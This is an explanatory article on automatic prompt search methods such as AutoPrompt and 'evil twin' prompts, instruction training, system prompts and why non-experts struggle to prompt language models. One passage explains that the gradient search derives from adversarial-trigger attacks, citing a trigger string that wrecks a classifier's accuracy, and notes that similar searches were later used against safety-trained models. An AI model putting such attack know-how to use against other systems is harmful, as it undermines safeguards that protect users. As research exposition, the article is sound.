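# Automatic prompting methods, and why non-experts struggle to prompt language models

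## Prompts, and how a language model uses them

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to make it perform a task. It can be a six-word question to ChatGPT or several pages of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation with its customers. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead a model to different answers. Since 2020, researchers have built programs that search for good prompts. In roughly the same years, others have watched people without AI training write prompts and recorded where those prompts failed. Both lines of research are relevant to how easily the public can use these models.

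### Tokens, embeddings and prediction

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000. For each token in its vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The list has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

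Anyone with access to the model can slightly change the numbers in a word's embedding, which is not possible with the word itself. A tiny increase in one of these numbers slightly raises or lowers a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The gradient gives the direction and rate of that change for all the input numbers at once. Developers use gradients mainly to train models, but AutoPrompt, a program from 2020, uses them to pick words for a prompt. Ordinary users can't improve a prompt this way because a chat window gives no access to these numbers.

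GPT-3 and the models behind today's chatbots continue text. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The prompt is the start of the text, and the answer is the continuation. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers.

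BERT is a masked language model. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. A GPT model, by contrast, uses only the words to the left. A masked model is therefore suited to filling a gap in an existing text but poorly suited to writing a page of new text. The earliest prompt search in the cases below ran on masked models, so its prompts look like fill-in-the-blank exercises.

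### One task in three forms

Take the task of deciding whether a film review is positive, and a review that consists of the words "a real joy." Someone can put the task to a model in at least these ways:

| Form of the prompt | Text that goes into the model | How the answer comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | a real joy. this movie was ____. | A program compares the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible" in the blank |
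| Instruction | Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative? a real joy. | The model continues the text, ideally with "positive" |
| Instruction with examples | Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative? Review: two wasted hours. Sentiment: negative. Review: warm and very funny. Sentiment: positive. Review: a real joy. Sentiment: | The model continues the text, and the examples show what form the answer should take |

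Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wrote the fill-in-the-blank version by hand in *AUTOPROMPT*, as a baseline for their search program. Its wording only has to make the correct word more likely than the wrong one, and it states no task. With this template, a masked model called RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, while BERT classified 63.2% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Shin and colleagues describe writing such prompts as guesswork, because it is unclear what makes one phrasing better than another, or whether a phrasing that works for one model will work for the next.

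The question in the instruction version comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). When a model answers in free text, it may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes the word "yes" itself look less likely than it should. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by adding a list of the permitted answers to the end of each classification prompt.

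In their work on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues mainly studied the effect of putting examples in the prompt. They compared an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), and a prompt with as many examples as would fit ("few-shot"), typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% correctly, respectively. The model itself stayed the same throughout, whereas in fine-tuning developers change the model's internal numbers by further training, usually on thousands of examples or more. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training.

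Examples also settle questions that an instruction leaves open, for people as well as models. Brown and colleagues mention the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash". A human assistant would not know from this which columns to use, or whether to include women's records, junior records or the full history.

### What instruction training changed

OpenAI trained the first released version of GPT-3 to predict the next token of text that came mostly from the internet. On web pages, requests are not always followed by answers. According to the business magazine Fortune (2022), a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get more phrases of the same kind instead of an explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. Given a request in French for a short story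 about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. This is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could come from a list of writing exercises, but it is useless as a reply.

Instruction training is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each that put the task into words, and trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on the result. They tested it on kinds of task they had left out of the training. Without any examples in the prompt, it did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same tasks without the worded instructions gave substantially worse results, which suggests that the gain did not come from practice on many tasks alone.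 In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction training lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked mostly from requests that customers had typed. They hired 40 contractors to write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model would score highly, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred them 71% of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included examples, so a plain request to InstructGPT usually beat a carefully prepared one to GPT-3.

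The training seems to have added little new ability. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompt engineering alone. The process used less than 2% as much computation and data as the original training.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It did worse on requests that combined several conditions, such as one for ten films from the 1930s set in France. It also tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories.

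The prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a page for developers. For most of the project, those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues say they do not represent all users. The preference figures are good evidence that instruction training helped people who had sought out a language model in 2021, but weaker evidence that it helps a member of the public who opens a chatbot with a worry and no idea what information to give it.

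### System prompts and user messages

A chatbot user supplies only part of the text that the model processes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot, and user messages from the person typing. Where instructions conflict, OpenAI's take precedence over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the version OpenAI published in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) found this order fundamentally unchanged.

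People usually call the standing text at the start of a conversation the system prompt, whether the model's maker or an outside developer wrote it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes the system prompts for its own website and mobile apps. These include the current date at the start of every conversation and an instruction to put computer code in a particular format. Spending days on the wording of a system prompt can be worthwhile because it shapes every conversation in the product, while a user's message serves one person on one occasion.

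Users usually cannot see the system prompt. OpenAI notes that they may not know such messages exist, and that the developer's goals may differ from theirs. ChatGPT also drops parts of a conversation that grows too long, and the user may not know this. Someone who gets a strange answer therefore has trouble telling whether the cause was their own wording, an instruction they never saw, or the loss of an earlier message.

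OpenAI wants its models to fill in some of what users leave unsaid. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October 2026 version, states that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. How much a model can infer depends on the evidence in the text. It can infer from a hurried message that the writer wants a short answer, but it cannot infer a symptom that nobody has mentioned.

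### The developer's situation and the user's

Suppose a developer's product sorts thousands of film reviews. The developer has a set of reviews with known answers and a metric, which is a rule for scoring outputs. The obvious metric here is accuracy, the share of reviews the model classifies correctly. The developer can then compare any two prompts by running both, or have a program compare hundreds.

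When a developer tries hundreds of prompts and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the prompt's accuracy. Suppose 200 prompts are equally good, each right on 70% of reviews in the long run, and the developer tests each on 50 reviews. If their errors are independent, the luckiest prompt will typically get 43 of 50 right, or 86%, but on new reviews it would drop back to about 70%. Careful researchers therefore keep some examples out of the search and use them only to test the winner. Shin and colleagues chose their prompts with one set of reviews and reported accuracy on a separate set.

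Testing of this kind is routine enough that OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, explains how to design tests for products already in use. Developers also repeat this work when new models come out. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises them to review their existing prompts and avoid overloading the model with text.

Many tasks have no metric as convenient as accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a sample of customers' prompts by purpose, and about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while 3.5% were for classification. A story or a letter has no answer key, so a developer improving prompts for such work needs human judges or some substitute for them.

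A member of the public is worse placed, with only one request, no stock of similar cases with known answers, and often no way to check the reply, since people tend to ask about what they do not know. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, describes people who find the models powerful but hard to control, are unsure how much detail to give and which facts to include, and start from scratch every time. A traveller who asks for the best time of year to visit Paris is likely to get a general answer. Adding that they like the off-season gets a more useful one, but the traveller first has to realise that this is worth mentioning. Automatic prompt search offers little help, and Zhang and colleagues class it among the methods out of reach for ordinary users.

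Developers find prompting hard because they can't tell from a prompt's wording how well it will score, and have to test it repeatedly on a particular model to find out. Members of the public struggle because they have to include everything relevant about their case in the request, and a fluent reply gives them little sign of what they left out.

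## AutoPrompt: using gradients to search for a prompt

AutoPrompt is a program that adds a few tokens to a model's input and uses gradients to choose which ones. When Shin and colleagues published it in 2020, developers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it. Shin and colleagues mainly wanted to measure what a model had already learned from its original training, without training it further. Saving people the trouble of writing prompts was a side benefit.

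Fine-tuning makes it hard to measure what a model learned in its original training. A fine-tuned model that classifies film reviews well may have learned to do so in that training or from the thousands of labelled reviews it saw afterwards. Researchers also used probing classifiers, small programs that they train to predict something, such as whether a review is positive, from the numbers inside a model. But the classifier may have learned the task by itself. Shin and colleagues thought prompting was a cleaner test because it doesn't change the model. They reasoned that if some prompt gets the right answers out of the model, the model must have contained at least that much knowledge.

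### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

This reasoning came from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They built LAMA, a test of which facts a language model has learned. Most of its facts consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and hid the object. The model ranks the words in a fixed vocabulary by how well they fit the blank, and scores a point if the right word comes first. The relevant part of LAMA covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Every answer is a single token because BERT fills one blank at a time.

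Petroni and colleagues noticed that some templates worked better than others for the same relation. They therefore called their scores a lower bound, because a model that fails with one wording might succeed with another. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound by collecting alternative wordings from Wikipedia and by paraphrasing, so that "Obama worked as a ____" could replace "Obama is a ____ by profession". BERT's accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% to 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation, and to 39.6% when they combined the answers from several prompts.

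These prompts were all sentences that a person might write. AutoPrompt drops that restriction and lets a program choose any tokens in the vocabulary.

### How the search works

The method came from work on fooling classifiers. *HotFlip* (2017) used gradients to find a single character whose replacement makes a classifier misclassify the text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended this to short strings of words that cause the same error on almost any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut one model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. AutoPrompt runs nearly the same search, but for tokens that make the right answer more likely. Researchers later used similar searches to attack models trained for safety.

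The search starts from a template that fixes the order of the parts. For film reviews, the review comes first, then three to six trigger tokens, then the blank. Every review gets the same trigger tokens. Each one starts as the mask token, which BERT and RoBERTa use to mark a hidden word, so nobody has to supply any wording.

The program also needs a way to turn the model's guesses for the blank into a class. For each class it has a set of label tokens, and it adds up their probabilities:

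P(positive) = P(blank is "marvelous") + P(blank is "extraordinary") + …

The goal of the search is to maximize this sum for the correct class over a batch of training reviews.

To improve one trigger token, the program calculates the gradient of the logarithm of that sum with respect to the token's embedding. Call the gradient g, the embedding of the current token *old*, and the embedding of a possible replacement *new*. If the probability kept changing at the rate the gradient gives, the effect of the swap would be

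change in log-probability ≈ (*new* − *old*) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The part that involves *old* is the same for every replacement, so it has no effect on their order. The program therefore only has to calculate *new* · g for each word in the vocabulary. It keeps a shortlist of the k words with the highest values. Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 to 100.

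A gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and going from one word's embedding to another's is a large jump, so the estimates can be badly off. AutoPrompt therefore tries each shortlisted word in the prompt and runs the model to get the actual probability of the correct class, using a different batch of examples from the one that produced the shortlist. The best word stays in the prompt for the next round. After each round, AutoPrompt scores the current prompt on development data, which are examples it does not use to choose swaps, and at the end it returns the prompt that scored best.

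### Choosing the label tokens

For facts, the label token is the right answer, such as "Florence". For film reviews, a person can easily suggest "fantastic" and "terrible". Other classes are harder to express in one word. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. There is no obvious word for the blank that means "neither".

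AutoPrompt picks label tokens in two steps. First, it trains a simple classifier to predict the class from the numbers that the model computes at the blank, which gives one list of weights for each class. Second, it applies this classifier to the output embedding of every word in the vocabulary. A word's output embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to calculate how well the word fits a blank. The words that the classifier scores highest for a class become that class's label tokens. This works because the classifier and the model both take dot products with the same numbers at the blank, so a word whose output embedding resembles the weights for "positive" tends to get a high probability when the review looks positive.

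Many of the label tokens AutoPrompt chose make sense, such as "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor" for contradiction and "marvelous" for positive reviews. But it also chose "partnership" as a positive word and "unconstitutional" as a negative one, and for "neither" it found only fragments of words. Using three label tokens per class instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

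This step involves training on labelled examples, even though the language model stays the same. So for sentiment and inference, AutoPrompt needs somewhat more training than the case for prompting implies.

### One swap with invented numbers

Take a toy model whose embeddings have only two numbers. The review is "a real joy", the model currently gives "positive" a probability of 0.40, and the program wants to replace one trigger token, whose embedding is (0.2, 0.2). The gradient is (0.8, −0.5), which means that the probability goes up if the first number rises or the second falls. The vocabulary has four words:

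| Word | Embedding | Embedding · gradient | Estimated change in log-probability | P(positive) when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dialogue | (1.0, −0.4) | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | +0.94 | 0.46 |
| totally | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.48 + 0.35 = 0.83 | +0.77 | 0.61 |
| film | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 | +0.61 | not run |
| river | (−0.3, 0.5) | −0.24 − 0.25 = −0.49 | −0.55 | not run |

The estimated change is the product for the new word minus the product for the current token, which is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. With a shortlist of two, the program keeps "dialogue" and "totally", and "dialogue" has the higher estimate. But that estimate would take the probability from 0.40 to about 1.02, which is impossible. The gradient is useful for roughly ranking words, but it predicts the resulting probability poorly. When the program runs the model with each word in place, "totally" gives 0.61 and "dialogue"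 only 0.46, so "totally" goes into the prompt. "Film" might have done better still, but it missed the shortlist, so the program does not test it.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, in discussing HotFlip, that without the gradient estimate the model would have to be run separately for every possible swap. For BERT's 30,000 tokens, that would mean 30,000 runs to fill one position once. Drawing up AutoPrompt's shortlist takes about as much computation as one run of the model plus one gradient calculation, and a shortlist of 100 then needs 100 more runs, so the total is roughly 300 times less work.

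AutoPrompt tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Six trigger tokens allow about 7 × 10²⁶ combinations, too many for any program to check. The search for sentiment prompts, including trials of different settings, took two days on eight graphics processors.

### Results in 2020

Shin and colleagues tested two masked models that are very small by later standards: BERT, with 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa, with 355 million. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, they measured these accuracies, in per cent:

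| Model | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt | Probing classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 96.7 |

The same BERT model appears to have almost no grasp of sentiment with the handwritten prompt, but seems fairly competent with AutoPrompt's. The best prompt for RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, which a person would be unlikely to think of. Why such strings work, and whether they work on other models, are separate questions.

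The comparison is somewhat unfair to handwritten prompts, though. It included only one, written from intuition before the search began, with a single label word for each class. AutoPrompt learned from a large set of labelled reviews and could use up to five label words per class. Since extra label words alone added several points, some of the gap probably comes from them rather than from the trigger tokens. A person who tested twenty phrasings on the same reviews would probably have narrowed the gap further.

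The results for natural language inference were weaker. On a version of the SICK-E dataset with equal numbers of all three classes, AutoPrompt reached 69.3% accuracy with RoBERTa and 55.4% with BERT. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 84.0%. AutoPrompt's predictions of contradiction were the most reliable. With BERT, they were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% for predictions of "neither", the class for which the search had found only word fragments as labels.

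AutoPrompt did unexpectedly well when labelled examples were scarce, beating fine-tuning for RoBERTa on both tasks with a few hundred to a thousand examples. Shin and colleagues also considered it more practical to keep one model and store a short prompt for each task than to store a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each. They suggested that prompts might one day replace fine-tuning.

### Facts, and where handwriting won

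On LAMA, AutoPrompt raised BERT's accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% for the original handwritten templates. For most relations, it used about 1,000 training facts, none of which appeared in the test. To keep AutoPrompt from putting common answers into the prompt, Shin and colleagues barred it from using proper nouns or any word that was a correct answer in the training facts. They concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

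The average hides enormous differences between relations. These are some of the scores for BERT, in per cent, with five trigger tokens:

| Handwritten template | Handwritten | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| X is affiliated with the Y religion | 0.6 | 75.3 |
| X plays Y music | 0.8 | 55.4 |
| X is Y citizen | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| X is located in Y (continent) | 25.4 | 70.4 |
| X was born in Y | 21.1 | 19.9 |
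| X is a member of Y | 67.1 | 54.2 |
| X is the capital of Y | 73.9 | 40.2 |

The handwritten template beat AutoPrompt on six of the 41 relations. Shin and colleagues attribute the differences between relations to how easy each one is to put into words. "Was born in" is already clear and hard to improve on. But "X plays in Y position" doesn't mention sport, and BERT got only 0.5% right with it. BERT got 41.7% right with AutoPrompt's ungrammatical replacement, which included "striker", "ice", "baseman" and "defensive".

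That does not explain a loss of more than 30 points on capitals. The program may have lost partly because it had only 310 training facts for "capital of", while most relations had 1,000. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, guess that few prompts work well for this relation, so a search that changes one token at a time is unlikely to find them. Their main findings suggest a less flattering explanation.

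### Reading an answer or remembering it

Shin and colleagues also tested AutoPrompt on relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things are related from a given sentence. The prompt contained a sentence that stated the fact, followed by the subject, the trigger tokens and the blank. For example, the sentence might say that the actor Ryo Kase was born in Yokohama, and BERT then had to fill the blank with "Yokohama". With AutoPrompt's prompts, BERT was right 90.7% of the time. A 2017 system built for this task was right 58.0% of the time, even though the researchers had adjusted the scoring in its favour.

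BERT could be getting these answers from the sentence or from memory. To find out which, Shin and colleagues replaced the answer in each sentence with a random alternative, for example changing Ryo Kase's birthplace to Yorkshire, and counted only the new answer as correct. They also reran the prompt search on the altered sentences. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 56.4%, and RoBERTa's from 60.3% to 29.0%. The older system stayed at 58.8% because it used only the sentence. A good part of BERT's apparent reading skill was therefore recall. The search did help BERT use the sentence, since AutoPrompt's prompts still did about twice as well on the altered sentences as the handwritten ones, which got 28.0%.

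### Limits

Shin and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. It needs labelled examples, whereas a person can write a prompt from general knowledge of the task. In early trials, neither handwritten prompts nor AutoPrompt's did much better than chance on two other datasets, one testing whether two questions mean the same thing and the other whether one sentence follows from another. They were right not to conclude that BERT contains no information about paraphrase, since failing to find a good prompt does not show that none exists.

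The AutoPrompt paper also calls the search "sometimes brittle". The search is greedy, meaning it makes the best available single-token swap at each step, so it can get stuck on a prompt that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help a great deal.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, found that AutoPrompt's good results did not carry over to other datasets for the same task. They ran it with the same RoBERTa model on two more inference datasets, using 200 training examples from each. Its average accuracy was 68.3% on one and 37.7% on the other, MNLI, where guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. A handwritten prompt combined with fine-tuning got 95.1% and 65.5%, but little of that gap can be attributed to the prompts themselves, because only the handwritten one was used with a retrained model.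 They also found that ordinary fine-tuning beat AutoPrompt on small training sets, the reverse of the 2020 results for RoBERTa. AutoPrompt's advantage with scarce data seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

The last weakness Shin and colleagues mention is unbalanced data. In the standard version of SICK-E, 56.7% of the pairs belong to the "neither" class, so always answering "neither" would score almost as well as AutoPrompt with RoBERTa, which got 65.0%. On the balanced version, where guessing is much less effective, it got 69.3%. They report that when one class dominates the training data, the search often produces a prompt that just makes the most common answer more likely, and they suggest balancing the data beforehand. This bias is also a problem for measuring knowledge, which is AutoPrompt's purpose, because a prompt that makes BERT more likely to output "French" will score well on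 any test in which many answers are "French", regardless of what BERT has learned about the people in question.

### Whether the prompts found facts or supplied them

Zhong and colleagues found that patterns in one set of facts can help predict another set. People had assumed that little would carry over, since learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born. The researchers fitted two simple statistical programs, without a language model, to AutoPrompt's training facts and tested them on LAMA. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and was right 17.3% of the time. The other also used the words in the subject's name and was right 24.6% of the time. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. On the "member of" relation, it scored 59.6%, compared with 54.2% for AutoPrompt using BERT.

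This shows that the training facts contain usable hints, but a five-token prompt might be too short to carry them. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the prompt search on two damaged versions of BERT. In one, they replaced the input embeddings with random numbers, so the model no longer had any information about what the words meant. AutoPrompt still found prompts that gave some correct answers, and those answers can only have come from the training facts. In the other, they made every number in the model random, and AutoPrompt got nothing right. Their own method, OptiPrompt, still got some answers right. It uses a soft prompt, made of learned numbers that need not correspond to any words, and this makes the search easier.

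With the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for a person's position or office made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test, so it was right only about bishops. The rule against proper nouns and correct answers in the prompt did not prevent this. AutoPrompt's 70.4% on the continent relation may also reflect a common answer, since always answering "Antarctica" would score 72%.

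Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA in two. They called a fact easy if a program could predict it from the training facts alone, either the simple one that looked at names or a damaged BERT after fine-tuning. All other facts were hard. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Prompts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
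| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by 2.4 points on the hard ones. (Its overall score is slightly lower than in the original paper, probably because of a difference in vocabulary.) Its losses on capitals are consistent with this pattern. Each capital belongs to one country, so there is no common answer to guess, and the simple programs got under 1% of these questions right. A search can gain least from its training facts on such questions, and the handwritten templates did best on them.

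More than the 2.4 points may be real, since a fact can be easy to guess and also stored in BERT. Handwritten templates, which involve no training facts, also do much better on the easy facts than on the hard ones. A cleverer program might be able to guess some of the hard facts too. OptiPrompt's 33.0% on hard facts, almost 9 points above the handwritten templates, is decent evidence that searching for a prompt can bring out facts that ordinary wording misses, but the evidence for AutoPrompt is much weaker.

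In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) were more critical. They built a second test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. A model that retrieves facts should give a very different mix of answers on the two tests, but BERT gave nearly the same mix on both, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined or made by AutoPrompt. With the handwritten templates, its accuracy dropped from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new test. They also hid the subject, so that BERT saw only "____ was born in ____", and compared its guesses with how often each answer occurs in LAMA. Prompts whose guesses matched those frequencies more closely scored higher on the real questions. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "X used to work in Y" got 11.0%, while the mined prompt "X was born in Y" got 40.3%. The second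 prompt expresses the wrong relation but scores higher because it leads BERT to guess answers that are common in LAMA. In their view, earlier researchers had been selecting prompts that suited the dataset.

This goes a little too far, because a prompt can shift the guesses for a legitimate reason. The template "X is Y citizen" got 0.0%. An adjective fits that blank naturally, and BERT offered "Danish" for the Norwegian Jens Evensen, but the answer key contains the names of countries. AutoPrompt's prompt led BERT to "Norway". Part of the 46.7% on this relation must come from getting BERT to answer in the right form, much as a person might rephrase a badly worded question. That adds no facts about Evensen, but it also isn't the same as retrieving one.

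Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Give Me the Facts!* and considered it still unclear whether optimised prompts score better because new knowledge leaks in through the prompt. It does seem settled that AutoPrompt's 43.3% is not a lower bound on what BERT knew, because the bound holds only if the prompt contributes nothing, and these prompts contributed a good deal.

### Measuring knowledge without a search

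Going back to a single handwritten prompt doesn't solve the problem. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote at least five prompts with the same meaning for each of 32 relations. On the relation for languages spoken, the larger version of BERT scored from 3.9% to 65.4%, depending on the prompt. The result can therefore depend heavily on wording that the researcher may hardly have thought about. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than even the best single template brings out, so scores from prompts can be too low as well as too high.

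One response is to use no wording at all. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives the model only a series of examples, from which it has to infer both the question and the form of the answer. The method requires no prompt engineering or adjustment for each model, and it brought out more facts than earlier methods. The examples still give the model some information about what typical answers look like, so some of the worry about common answers remains.

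Researchers now face the same question about fine-tuning, where it matters more because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability the model already has, whereas teaching a new one takes more of both. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. For each example, they record the model's error just before training on it and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum of these differences, in bits, is the amount of generally useful information the model has learned from the data. Random labels give a value near zero, because they contain no rule to learn. A measure like this would have been useful in the argument over AutoPrompt, where the two sides disagreed about the source of the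 extra correct answers.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the facts a model has stored from those it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article text up to where the answer appears, then had it either continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the same fact without the article, two in each direction, such as what a band's first venue was and which band first played at that venue. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it answers all four correctly more than half the time. No program tunes the questions to raise the score, so they can't encode answers from examples used for tuning.

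By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without first writing out intermediate steps. They failed most often on obscure facts and on questions that reversed the order in which the article mentioned things. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

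## Unreadable prompts: why they work and whether they transfer

Some of the words in AutoPrompt's best sentiment prompt for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", have plausible explanations. Film reviewers use "atmosphere" and "dialogue", and "totally" comes just before the blank, where an adjective such as "marvelous" would fit. "Alot" and "Clone" are harder to explain. These are guesses based only on reading the prompt. To find out what a token does, researchers have to remove or replace it and run the model again, as several groups have done with similar strings.

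### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable strings that do the same job as an ordinary prompt. They took 100 ordinary instructions, had a model called Vicuna write 100 answers to each, and looked for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They measured how far a candidate was from the original by

distance = average over the answers of [log P(answer given original) − log P(answer given candidate)]

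which is zero if the two prompts make every answer equally likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4, given the same answers and asked to guess the prompt, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a distance of 19.4.

The garbled string is closer in meaning to the original than it looks. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's fluent guess left out the number and added a mention of a garden. Some of the readable words may also be left over from the text the search started with, because the method worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess. It beat that guess on 92% of prompts when it started there, compared with 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

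Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the strings more readable. They excluded about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, leaving only pieces of English words. This made no clear difference to the match, so the foreign characters are not essential. Penalising unlikely wording made the match worse.

### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed 208 such strings. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia, then used a gradient search to find ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. One string contains "autoimmune", "antibodies" and some gibberish, and ends in "they". The model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

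They first deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings. Roughly a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary, probably because the search has to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would work. Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds, often with unrelated meanings. These tokens are fillers, which can't be deleted without changing the continuation but can be replaced by many different tokens. Others had only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

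The last token of the unreadable prompts mattered by far the most, and replacing it nearly always ruined the result. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within these prompts never occur side by side in the model's training data, but the last token and the first word of the continuation do so about as often as neighbouring words in normal text.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in AutoPrompt's own prompts for retrieving facts. They deleted each of the five tokens in turn, and BERT's performance fell most when they deleted the last. BERT's prompt for where something is located begins "contrasts slalomgraphers" but ends "headquartered in", and its prompt for manufacturers begins "isn altitudes binary" but ends "marketed by".

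The order of the tokens in these strings matters too, so they are more than loose lists of keywords. Shuffling the tokens cut the accuracy of BERT's prompts to 23% of its former level. In the 2024 experiments, shuffling nearly always stopped the model from producing the original continuation, even with the last token left in place. The researchers suggest that shuffling breaks up short groups of tokens, such as the pieces of a single word.

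Ordinary text behaved similarly. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and shuffling the tokens disrupted it as much as it did for the strings. The passages were about four times as long as the strings, so more of their tokens were expendable, but the model's insensitivity to much of its input is evidently not specific to gibberish.

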